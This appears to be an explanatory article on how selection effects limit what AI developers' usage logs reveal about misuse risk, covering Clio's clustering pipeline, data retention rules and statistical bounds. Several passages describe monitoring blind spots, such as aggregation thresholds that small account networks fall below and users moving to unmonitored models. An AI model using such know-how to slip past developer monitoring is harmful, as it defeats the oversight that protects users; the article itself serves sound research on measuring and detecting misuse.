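# Selection effects that limit what a developer's own usage data reveals about AI risk

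## What usage data is and how developers look for risks in it

Usage data, or usage logs, are the records that an AI developer keeps of conversations, API calls and agent actions on its own services. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model. An agent is a model that can use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, use these records to enforce their rules, study what people do with their products, and look for signs of risks that nobody thought to test for.

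Usage logs are useful for studying risk because they record what people actually did with a model, on a scale that no laboratory test can match. But they cover only one developer's service, and only the period when it kept records. Someone planning serious harm can use a different model, future users aren't in the logs yet, and much harm happens after the conversation ends. How well a developer can judge risk from its logs depends on how large these gaps are, which it can't measure from the logs alone.

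### What a developer records

The developer of a chat product stores whole conversations, but keeps some longer than others. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a consumer's chat from its storage within 30 days of the consumer deleting it. If the user has agreed to let Anthropic train on the chats, it may keep de-identified copies for up to five years. It can keep chats that automated classifiers flag as breaking the usage policy for two years, and the classifiers' scores for seven. The data that remains therefore depends partly on users' choices and partly on what the classifiers already recognise as harmful.

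Developers keep records of API traffic for less time. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these can contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers that scored them.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's own machine but sends every prompt and model output over the network, as Anthropic's *Data usage* explains. It sends operational measurements separately. These exclude code and file paths and are off by default for most customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud. Because Claude Code is its own product, Anthropic can link the requests in a session and follow a piece of work from start to finish. For agents that customers build on the API, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to tell which requests belong together, so its researchers analysed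 single tool calls (one use of one tool) in isolation.

Some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the developer generally does not keep their inputs and outputs. OpenAI offers these contracts to approved API customers, and its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that staff cannot review the content either, except for images that a scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's exception is wider, since it may keep a Claude Code session for up to two years if its systems flag a policy violation.

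### Why look without a list

Large developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that list in advance the capabilities they consider most dangerous, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In these frameworks, developers also explain how they will test for those capabilities and commit to certain safeguards when a model reaches a given threshold. A hazard that is missing from the list has no test or threshold.

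Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave, has a similar weakness, since testers try the attacks they can think of. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) argues that evaluations and red-teaming work from the top down and depend on knowing what to look for. Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations"), which Anthropic announced in December 2024, works from the bottom up. It groups usage records by similarity to see what patterns emerge, without a prior list of risks. For example, a group of a few thousand oddly similar requests could reveal a way of using the model for spam that nobody had predicted.

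### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system in enough detail to trace how it handles a conversation. Analysts start with a random sample of traffic or a narrower one. Before the 2024 US elections, for example, a small model labeled each chat yes or no for whether it had anything to do with American politics, and Clio processed the chats labeled yes.

The system then extracts attributes, which the paper calls facets. A program can count some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, a model reads the transcript and writes a short answer, such as one or two sentences on what the user wanted. Its instructions are to leave out names and other identifying details. The system then sorts these summaries instead of the chats.

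Next comes embedding. A language model built for the purpose turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, a point in a space where summaries with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm called k-means divides the points into k clusters. It looks for k centres, μ₁ to μₖ, that make the total squared distance from each point xᵢ to its nearest centre as small as it can:

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

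The algorithm assigns each conversation to the cluster with the nearest centre, so even a conversation unlike any other ends up in a cluster with chats that resemble it only loosely. Anthropic does not publish its values of k, the number of clusters, because they would help an attacker work out how much coordinated activity could pass without forming a separate cluster.

A larger model names each cluster and writes a two-sentence description that distinguishes it, using 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 closest summaries from outside. In research runs, Clio also applies an aggregation threshold, the minimum number of accounts or conversations a cluster needs before analysts may see it. A final automated check removes any description that still contains private information.

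Thousands of clusters are too many to read, so the model sorts them into a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to a parent and renames the parents to fit their contents. In a hierarchy of L levels, each level has about (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)) times as many clusters as the one below it. The paper's cost example has three levels, with 1,000 clusters at the bottom (n_base) and 10 at the top (n_top), so the factor is one tenth and the middle level has 100 clusters. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that such a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

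Finally, an analyst explores the clusters on a map or a tree. The analyst can colour them by another attribute, such as the share of requests that Claude refused, and zoom in on whatever looks strange.

For safety work, Anthropic runs a version of Clio without the aggregation threshold or the final privacy check. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The company used this version to find a network of automated accounts producing keywords for search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts were asking for the same thing on the same topic. Other clusters led staff to accounts that generated sexual role-play from one shared prompt template, and to people reselling access to Claude.

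Clio also exposed errors in the company's existing safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often the classifiers flagged its conversations. The two agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a résumé.

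These finds are useful but fall short of the paper's goal of discovering "unknown unknowns". Anthropic's rules already prohibited spam networks, explicit content and resale, but the company had not known who was breaking those rules or in what pattern. The paper also describes a run after the October 2024 launch of a feature that let Claude operate a computer. It says the run helped staff refine their safeguards, but names no new kind of harm that the run uncovered.

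### What the accuracy test checks

Clio relies on many model judgements and could easily produce a neat but false picture. Tamkin and colleagues therefore tested whether it could recover a known distribution of topics. They wrote 20 broad categories by hand, such as financial planning. A version of Claude trained without the usual refusals generated subcategories and opening prompts, and Claude extended each prompt into a full conversation, which gave 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without seeing the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It placed 94% of the chats correctly, compared with 5% expected from random guessing.

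Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 chats about "concerning" topics, such as drug manufacture and extremism, which matter most for safety. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the model's evasiveness, which they think also lowered the quality of the test chats, and part to overlap between categories. The results were better when reviewers checked 200 real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate, and 98% of the summaries of conversations that the safety systems had flagged.

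The test measures only how Clio handles conversations it already has. It can't show whether a sample leaves anyone out, because the researchers made the 19,476 chats themselves and none could be missing. Real traffic has a sampling frame, the set of users and conversations from which a study could draw its sample, and people outside it have no chance of appearing. If every user with a dangerous purpose left Claude, Clio would still score 94% on the test. The test also reveals little about very small groups, because the researchers scored Clio on categories that averaged nearly a thousand chats each.

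### What developers use now

Clio was built when most usage data was chat. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that earlier systems embedded, clustered and summarised other kinds of text, but claim the first in-depth analysis of direct traffic on a major AI assistant. Anthropic now applies the same approach to agents. For its 2026 study of autonomy, it drew 998,481 tool calls from its public API, had Claude score each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, grouped similar actions, and left out any group with too few calls or customers. In a later study, it analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026.

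OpenAI publishes a regular series called Signals. Its *Signals individual data* draws on a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026, all from accounts that individuals generally manage for themselves. OpenAI designed Signals to show who uses AI, where adoption is growing and what people use it for, so it is unlikely to reveal hazards.

On the enforcement side, both companies have concluded that checking one request at a time is not enough. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable class of models, even for customers who otherwise have zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. This pattern shows only when the requests are viewed together. In August 2026, OpenAI instead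 previewed a system that automatically looks for patterns across a customer's interactions and gives its staff only a limited signal about the type of risk. If the system works as described, OpenAI will be able to act on some misuse that its researchers cannot read about.

### Three claims that need different evidence

A developer may want to use its usage data to support a claim that a risk occurs, is rare, or is absent. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need very different evidence.

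One confirmed case is enough to show that a risk occurs, so the spam network is proof regardless of how unusual Claude's users are or how many spammers Anthropic missed. But cases can be hard to confirm. One of the riskiest clusters in the 2026 API study consisted of hidden code for stealing access keys, and Anthropic believes that many such apparent thefts were tests of the model.

Calling something rare is a claim about its prevalence, the share of users or conversations that have a given property. A developer's logs let it calculate that share only among its own users or conversations. If three in a million consumer chats on one service involve some dangerous request, that rate describes only consumer chats on that service. Applying it to everyone who uses AI assumes that people outside the sampling frame behave like those inside it, an assumption that is weakest for dangerous users.

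To prove that a behaviour is absent, a developer would need complete records and a search method that never misses. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio cannot prove this, because pipeline errors or deliberate evasion could hide the behaviour. An empty search result is still some evidence of absence, which is stronger if the search was likely to find the behaviour had it been there.

### Where the bias comes from

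This problem is called a selection effect, which means that the records observed differ from the population of interest because of how they come to be observed. In usage data it has three main sources. First, some users leave. When a developer tightens its safeguards, a person with a harmful aim can move to another provider or to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run where its developer sees no logs. If a hundred people write malware and ninety of them use downloaded models, the developer's logs can contain ten at most. Second, some users have not yet arrived. By Anthropic's account, Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so a study that finished in December could not have included any of the newcomers. Third, a good deal of harm happens outside the conversation that contributed to it. The log of a chat that produced a persuasive letter looks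 the same whether the letter went to a creative-writing class or to a pensioner who then emptied her savings account.

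## The statistics of a sample that people can leave

Three quantities determine how far a share calculated from usage logs lies from the true share in the population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that they multiply:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the share among recorded people minus the share among everyone. The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of the property across the population. For a yes-or-no property that a share p of people have, it equals √(p(1 − p)). If everyone were alike in this respect, σ would be zero and a single record would give the right answer. The middle factor depends on f, the share of the population that the log covers. It shrinks to zero as f approaches 1 and grows without limit as f approaches zero.

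Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between two variables. The first is 1 for people included in the log and 0 for everyone else, and the second is 1 for people who have the property and 0 for everyone else. If people with the property are less likely to be in the log, ρ is negative and the property is less common in the log than in the population. If inclusion is random, ρ is zero on average.

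The formula follows from a few lines of algebra. If R is the first column and G the second, the average of G among recorded people is the population average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves Cov(R, G)/f. R is a column of ones and zeros with average f, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)) and the covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ. Dividing by f gives the formula. The derivation does not depend on why people are missing, so the formula holds for any dataset in which the recorded values are correct.

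### A log that covers half of all users

Suppose a billion people use AI and 100,000 of them are malicious. One platform has half of all users but only a tenth of the malicious ones, because most malicious users prefer services that don't monitor them.

| | On the platform | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Others | 499,990,000 | 499,910,000 | 999,900,000 |
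| All users | 500,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The platform's log shows one malicious user in 50,000, but the true rate is one in 10,000, so the error is 0.00002 − 0.0001 = −0.00008. Since f is one half, the middle factor is 1. The standard deviation is √(0.0001 × 0.9999), or about 0.01, so ρ is about −0.008.

That correlation is close to the worst possible in this example, though it would seem negligible in most research. Meng gives the mathematical limits on ρ, which here cannot fall below about −0.01, the value it would take if every malicious user stayed away. Random sampling would typically produce a correlation of around 1/√N, where N is the population size. For a billion people that is about 0.00003, some 250 times smaller than the platform's.

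Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, meaning the size of the simple random sample that would be equally accurate on average:

n_eff ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

The platform's effective sample size is about 15,600. Its records of 500 million people are no better for estimating the prevalence of malicious users than a random sample of 15,600 people, which would contain one or two malicious users on average and often none. This measure differs from the older effective sample size in survey research. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that the older measure accounts for uneven weights but ignores any remaining selection bias. The log is far better than the small sample for finding cases, since it contains records of 10,000 malicious users whose methods the developer can study.

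An analyst who forgot about selection would be very confident in the wrong answer. The usual 95% confidence interval for 500 million records runs from about one in 51,000 to one in 49,000, but the truth lies 400 standard errors from the estimate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies his framework to a poll for the 2024 US presidential election. It shows that in a close race, if f and ρ stay the same while the sample and population grow, the distance from the truth, counted in standard errors, rises with the square root of the sample size.

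Meng's own example was the 2016 election, for which he used a large online survey to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and planning to vote for Donald Trump. He then supposed that all the pre-election polls together had reached 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. With that correlation, their combined result would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The margin of error would be around 5 percentage points, compared with 0.06 points if the 2.3 million responses were a random sample.

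Even a sample of 99% of a population can miss most of the people with a rare property, because they can fit into the missing 1%. The post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) describes the intuition that such a sample will have almost no error, even if the sampling was somewhat biased, but this is true only in absolute terms. If the platform grew to 990 million users without gaining any malicious ones, malicious users would make up one in 99,000 of the users in its log. The effective sample size would fall to about 12,400.

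A developer cannot calculate ρ from its own log, because everyone in the log has the same value, 1, in the first column. Pollsters learn how large their errors were when the votes are counted, and Meng suggests using errors from past elections as a guide to future ones. There is no such count of malicious AI users, so a developer needs evidence from outside its service.

The formula also assumes that the developer knows which users are malicious. Suppose a classifier finds all 10,000 malicious users but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 honest users. That adds 50,000 false flags, so about one user in 8,300 is flagged in the log, which is close to the truth by accident. *Big data, big problems* (2021) criticises the framework for leaving out such errors. It responds to a study that used ρ to explain why two huge COVID-19 surveys overestimated vaccination in the US, and argues that no single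 number can determine whether a survey suits every purpose.

A biased usage log can still track a trend if the platform's share of malicious users stays constant. If the number of malicious users doubled everywhere and a tenth of them still used the platform, the count in the log would double too. But if the count fell after the platform tightened its safeguards, the cause could be displacement, in which harmful activity moves to another model or provider when one becomes harder or riskier to use.

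### The range that the log leaves open

An analyst who knows nothing about the missing users can still calculate the range of possible answers. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, did this for surveys in which some people do not respond. The true share is a weighted average of two groups:

p = f × (share among recorded people) + (1 − f) × (share among unrecorded people)

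The first product comes from the log. The share among unrecorded people must lie between 0 and 1, so substituting these limits gives the lowest and highest possible p. For the platform, the lower bound is 0.5 × 0.002%, or 0.001%, and the upper bound is 50.001%. From the log alone, we know that at least 10,000 of the billion users are malicious, but the number could be more than 500 million.

The width of this range is always 1 − f, so collecting more data about the same half of the population does not narrow it. Horowitz and Manski illustrate this with a long-running survey of young Americans. Of the 6,812 people in its random sample, 1,256 provided no information on whether they had a job in 1991. The true employment rate could therefore be anywhere from 63.6% to 82.1%. Ordinary sampling error moved each end of that range by only about one percentage point.

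Few people would believe that half of all AI users might be malicious, so some assumption about the missing half is reasonable. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) shows how much a weak assumption can narrow the range of possible answers. By April 6, 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, and those tests alone revealed almost nothing about the other 99.5%. But people generally needed symptoms or contact with an infected person to get a test, so Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. Together with assumptions about the tests' accuracy, this put the infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7%.

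For usage logs, the sensible assumption is the opposite, that people who stay off a monitored platform are at least as likely to be malicious as people who use it. Monitoring drives malicious users away, so the rate in the log is a minimum for people outside it, whereas the rate among tested people was a maximum for everyone else because sick people were more likely to be tested. In the example, this assumption raises the lower bound from 0.001% to 0.002% and leaves the upper bound at 50.001%.

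Lowering the maximum requires evidence about people who use other services. If research showed that they were at most 20 times as likely to be malicious as the developer's own users, the range would shrink to between one in 50,000 and about one in 4,800. The true rate in the example, one in 10,000, falls within that range.

### When a search finds nothing

Often a search for some particular hazard turns up no cases at all. If a share p of all messages contain a certain dangerous request, the chance that n randomly chosen messages include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of finding nothing solves

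(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and for large n the answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died because of an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the number of patients in the series, the risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100. Eypasch and colleagues considered it premature, perhaps irresponsible, to call an operation the method of choice based on one such series.

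If a random sample of a million messages contains no dangerous ones, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 3 per million, at 95% confidence. ChatGPT received 2.627 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to OpenAI's study of how people use it. At that volume, 3 per million is about 7,900 dangerous messages a day. To lower the limit to one a day, analysts would need to check 7.9 billion messages, or three full days of traffic, and find no dangerous ones. Researchers who forecast rare model behaviour have the same problem, since a model can pass every test prompt and still fail thousands of times a day in use.

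The rule assumes a perfect detector. If a classifier catches only one dangerous message in ten, the limit rises to 30 per million, or about 79,000 a day. The rule also assumes that messages are independent, which they aren't when one person sends many. A million messages from 50,000 people may reveal little more about rare kinds of user than one message from each person would.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to relying on the upper limit at all, because a deliberately cautious figure can backfire when used in a later calculation. It recommends combining the zero with whatever else is known. Suppose earlier evidence, about as informative as a million messages, had suggested a rate of one per million. After another million messages with no hits, the best estimate would be one in two million, or about 1,300 a day on ChatGPT.

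All of these figures cover only messages on the service. That matters much less when a search succeeds, since one confirmed case proves that such cases exist, however biased the log is. Manski and Molinari similarly trusted positive COVID tests more than negative ones. They assumed every positive result was correct, because medical experts thought false positives very unlikely, but allowed that 10% to 40% of people who tested negative were infected. A classifier's flag is less reliable than a positive test. In the example with 50,000 false flags, five flags in six were wrong, so someone has to check a flag before it can count as proof.

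With a few assumptions, an analyst can calculate how much an empty search reveals. Suppose that either 20 groups around the world are using AI for a new kind of attack or none are. If the groups exist, each has a 10% chance of using the developer's platform, and the search would recognise half of those that did. The search then has a 5% chance of finding any given group, and a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finding none of the 20. An analyst who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability of the 20 groups from 50% to 26% if the search finds nothing.

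If such groups always avoid the platform, the search will find nothing whether they exist or not, and the analyst's estimate should stay at 50%. A developer can estimate how often its search detects a case by running the search on synthetic conversations, as Tamkin and colleagues did with Clio, but it can't estimate from its logs how many of the groups avoid its service.

### Outcomes that safeguards hide

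Refusals and bans leave another gap because they prevent the events that would show whether they were necessary. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge grants release. Records of released defendants are a poor guide to how jailed defendants would have behaved, because judges had reasons for treating the two groups differently.

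D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls facing this problem at a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether an algorithm could choose borrowers better than its loan officers. When the algorithm rejected someone the officers had approved, the company could check whether that borrower had repaid the loan. It had no repayment data for applicants the algorithm approved but the officers had rejected, because they had never received a loan.

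When a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, the log contains the request and the refusal. It doesn't show whether the person was a student, could have followed the instructions, or later found them elsewhere. After a ban, the log also doesn't show whether the account's owner gave up or moved to another provider, so it looks the same whether bans have stopped all harm or displaced it.

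Worst-case bounds apply here too. D'Amour explains a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the uncertainty about a new policy is proportional to the share of cases that the old policy refused and the new one would accept. If a model refuses 2% of requests and a proposed version would answer half of those, nobody knows what would follow for 1% of all requests, which is 10 million a day on a service that receives a billion.

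The loan company learned about every default, but a developer rarely learns what a user did with an answer. It therefore lacks outcomes even for most of the requests it allows.

Lakkaraju and colleagues partly got around the problem by using differences in leniency between decision-makers. Their method, contraction, starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released. It removes those an algorithm rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, then compares failures to return among the remaining defendants with those among the defendants the stricter judge released. A developer that had run safeguards of different strictness could attempt something similar if it had some measure of harm. The Ben-Michael framework improves on this by pooling cases from two randomly assigned policies, which gives tighter bounds than using either policy alone for comparison.

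There is no lenient judge for the most dangerous requests, because every version of a model should refuse to help make nerve gas, and a developer can't responsibly switch off the refusals to see what happens. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes treating consistent decisions by experts as a sign that the decisions are correct. That is sensible for nerve gas, but it would also hide any mistake that all versions of a safeguard share.

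### When a correction can help

Survey researchers routinely correct for missing people by weighting. If young men are half as likely to respond as everyone else, each young man who does respond counts double. On the invented platform, weighting each malicious user by 10 and each of the others by about 2 would recover the true prevalence of one in 10,000. But to calculate the weight of 10, the developer would need to know how many malicious users there are elsewhere, which is what it set out to estimate.

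The developer could weight the data by something it knows, such as country. This gives the right answer if, within each country, the property is as common among people in the log as among people outside it. Horowitz and Manski stress that a survey's own data cannot test such a condition.

An analyst also can't tell from the weighted result whether the condition failed. Suppose the billion users live in two regions of equal size, and the platform has 400 million users in one and 100 million in the other. Malicious users avoid the platform to the same degree in both regions, so they make up one in 50,000 of the logged users in each. Giving the second region four times the weight corrects the regional balance, but the overall figure is still one in 50,000. As Horowitz and Manski point out, weighting changes nothing when the characteristics used to set the weights are unrelated to the outcome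 among the people observed. An analyst could easily mistake the unchanged figure for evidence that the condition held.

Weights can also make an estimate worse. In the employment survey, the published weights raised the estimated employment rate from 78.0% to 79.6%. The higher figure would be correct only if 86.7% of the people with missing data had jobs. But other researchers had found that people who dropped out of the survey were less likely to have been working beforehand.

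Weighting often reduces the error, but for large populations Meng sees little prospect of it bringing ρ down to the level that random sampling achieves, and highly uneven weights add error of their own. Weighting works best when people are missing for ordinary reasons. A developer that wanted to estimate how much of all AI use is programming could partly correct its figure by weighting for country and type of account, because most programmers who choose a rival service aren't trying to hide what they do.

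*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) addresses samples from which people are missing for unrecorded reasons. Heckman applied his method to women's labour supply, where researchers observe wages only for women who have jobs. Women who could earn relatively little may be more likely to stay out of work, and the available data may not explain why.

The method has two steps. The first uses data on everyone, including those whose outcome is missing, to estimate how likely each person was to be included. Each person gets a score z from this model, and the analyst turns the score into a correction term:

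λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. The term is large for people who were included against the odds, and who therefore probably have some unrecorded trait that brought them in. In the second step, the analyst adds λ to an ordinary regression for the outcome:

expected outcome if included = xβ + cλ

The first part, xβ, is the usual prediction from a person's recorded characteristics x. The coefficient c measures how closely the unrecorded reasons for inclusion are related to the outcome. If they are unrelated, c is zero and the ordinary regression needs no correction.

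In practice, the method needs a factor that affects whether a person is included but has no direct effect on the outcome. Without one, λ can be almost a straight-line function of the characteristics already in the regression, which then can't separate λ's effect from theirs. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, reviewed simulation studies and strongly recommended checking for this problem, called collinearity, before choosing an estimator. The standard version also assumes that the unrecorded influences follow a normal distribution. This is a strong assumption when the property of interest occurs in one person in 10,000, because the answer then depends on the extreme tail of the distribution.

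A developer can't carry out the first step of Heckman's method for malicious users of other services, because it has no data on them. It does have account details for its own customers whose conversations it doesn't keep. If it offered zero data retention to a random half of eligible customers, the offer would change which conversations it recorded without changing who the customers were. If customers behave the same way with and without retention, Heckman's method could help estimate how the unrecorded conversations differ from the recorded ones.

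## Studies of developers' own logs: who and what is missing

Applying these formulas to a real study requires knowing its sampling frame. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the frames for their studies in methods sections and footnotes. Most of the gaps in these frames have good reasons, such as users' privacy or contracts with customers, but several exclude the people and conversations that matter most for a study of risk.

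### The ChatGPT study

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. Language models labeled the messages by topic, by whether they were for work, and by the kind of response the user wanted, and no researcher read any of them.

The study covers ChatGPT's three consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro). It leaves out the Business, Enterprise and Education plans, and it doesn't cover the API. From the consumer plans, the researchers also removed:

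- users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages
- users who gave their age as under 18
- users who were not logged in
- conversations that users had deleted
- deactivated or banned accounts

These exclusions matter little for the study's purpose, which was to describe ordinary use and its economic value. In a study of risk, most of them would probably lead to an undercount of misuse. The banned accounts include people OpenAI had already caught breaking its rules. People with something to hide also have more reason than most to delete chats, opt out of training, or use ChatGPT without an account. Most people who delete a chat, though, are surely tidying up.

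The researchers left out logged-out users for consistency, because ChatGPT has worked without an account since April 2024 but their dataset held those users' messages only from March 2025. The age rule removes teenagers who gave their real age but keeps those who lied about it.

The study's totals cover more people than its percentages do. OpenAI counted every message on the consumer plans, including those from the excluded users. The researchers then used shares from the restricted sample to split that total into work and non-work messages. This method is reasonable for work, but could be badly inaccurate for something rare. Suppose one message in a million is dangerous among the included users and one in 100,000 among the excluded users, who send a tenth of all messages. The true rate is then 1.9 per million, nearly double the rate in the sample. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, the sample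 rate would give an estimate of 2,600 dangerous messages a day, when the true number would be about 5,000.

The sample is also tiny compared with the traffic. Even if ChatGPT had stayed at its June 2024 level of 451 million messages a day throughout the period, the researchers would have sampled only about one message in 170,000. The sample would almost certainly not include a dangerous request that somebody made once.

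If misuse were in the data, the labels would probably not show it. The topic classifier has 24 categories, such as translation, recipes and how-to advice, and none is for misuse. It would probably label a question about poisons as a request for specific information. The classifier also receives at most ten earlier messages from the conversation and only the first 5,000 characters of each message, so it could miss a purpose the user revealed fifty messages earlier.

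### Clio and the Economic Index

The results that Tamkin and colleagues published from Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping conversations, come only from the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, the company's chat product. They leave out Team and Enterprise customers, API users, and customers with zero data retention. The main sample was a million conversations from one week in October 2024.

The researchers sampled conversations directly for some analyses, but for others, such as the comparison of languages, they sampled Claude's replies and kept one per conversation, which favours long conversations. If the sample is a small part of all traffic, a conversation with 50 replies is about 50 times as likely to be included as a conversation with one. This is useful for studying long conversations, but the resulting percentages are not shares of all conversations.

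Anthropic has since used the same approach for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work and other purposes. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million Free and Pro conversations from August 2025. The sample excluded conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged as possible safety violations.

The researchers also dropped conversations that came through hosting services or VPNs, which can hide a user's location. This makes sense for a study of geography, because they inferred each user's country from an internet address. But the filter also excludes people who use a VPN to reach Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and probably many automated accounts.

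Some apparent abuse got through anyway. Utah ranked second in the United States, after Washington, DC, in use of Claude per working-age person. Appel and colleagues investigated and found that a notable fraction of the state's traffic might be coordinated abuse, though their checks suggested that it wasn't responsible for the results. In California, requests for help with basic numerical tasks were 3.7 times as common as they were nationally, and the researchers thought this might reflect abuse or people testing the model. They noticed both cases because the activity was large enough to distort a whole state's figures.

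Aggregation thresholds remove smaller patterns. In the September 2025 report, a figure for a country, or for one task in one country, requires at least 15 conversations and 5 accounts. A cluster of similar requests requires at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. In a sample of a million, 500 conversations is one in 2,000, so a use of Claude rarer than that would usually not get its own cluster.

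The threshold applies to the sample, so it is stricter than it sounds. If the researchers had sampled one conversation in ten, a spam network with one conversation per account would need about 5,000 accounts to appear. A network of 200 accounts would never appear, no matter how many conversations each account held.

Later reports cover more of Anthropic's products. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, added data from the more expensive Max plan. Anthropic (2026) then reported on usage in February, and Anthropic's report of June 2026 added separate data on Claude Code and on Cowork, a product for longer tasks that Claude carries out with less supervision.

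| Report | Period sampled | Access routes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues, September 2025 | August 2025 | Claude.ai Free and Pro; API customers responsible for about half of first-party API use |
| Appel and colleagues, January 2026 | November 13–20, 2025 | Claude.ai Free, Pro and Max; first-party API |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | February 5–12, 2026 | Claude.ai; first-party API |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Continuous, including April and May 2026 | Claude.ai chat, Cowork, Claude Code; first-party API |

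After the move to continuous sampling, the data include brief activity that a one-week sample would miss if it happened in the other 51 weeks of the year. Tax questions, for example, were eight times as common on April 14, 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

The researchers also can't follow API work from one request to the next, because nothing in the data links the requests. In the January report, Claude rated its own work successful in 67% of Claude.ai conversations but only 49% of API exchanges. Appel and colleagues suggest that longer conversations give users a chance to clarify and correct. The missing links may also contribute to the gap, because a single exchange from the middle of a job doesn't show whether the next one finished it. Classifiers can miss harm for the same reason, since a harmless-looking request may be one step in an attack.

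People who stopped using Claude are also missing. The March report found that users who had signed up at least six months earlier had more successful conversations than newer users. Anthropic notes that survivorship bias could partly explain this, because the data do not include people who signed up a year ago and then gave up. The missing people could include some who tried to misuse Claude, were refused, and went elsewhere.

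### Use through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Businesses can also use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, which sell access to AI models. Anthropic's June report defines the first-party API as traffic routed directly through Anthropic. Taken literally, this definition excludes everything customers do through those three services, although that is an inference from the wording.

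If so, the Economic Index can't show what share of all Claude use it covers, and f in Meng's formula is unknown even for Anthropic's own models. The missing customers probably also differ from the rest. A bank that already keeps its data with Amazon has an obvious reason to buy Claude there that a student lacks. The missing customers may be less likely than average to have malicious aims, but some build products for the public, and a fault in such a product could affect many people who have no account with Anthropic.

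For at least one of these routes, the gap also limits Anthropic's ability to detect misuse. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, Microsoft offers a version of Claude hosted on its Azure cloud. Prompts and responses stay within Azure, and Anthropic receives only usage metadata and content that safety systems have flagged. Anthropic can act on the flagged misuse, but it can't run a bottom-up analysis of the other conversations because it doesn't have them.

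### Gaps that safety teams share

Many of the exclusions apply only to published research. Safety staff work directly with flagged conversations, and a developer has to examine an account in some way before banning it. Anthropic's safety runs of Clio have no aggregation threshold and include some first-party API traffic, while the results published in the Clio paper exclude that traffic. A group of three accounts sending the same strange request could therefore show up in a safety run but would be left out of a research report.

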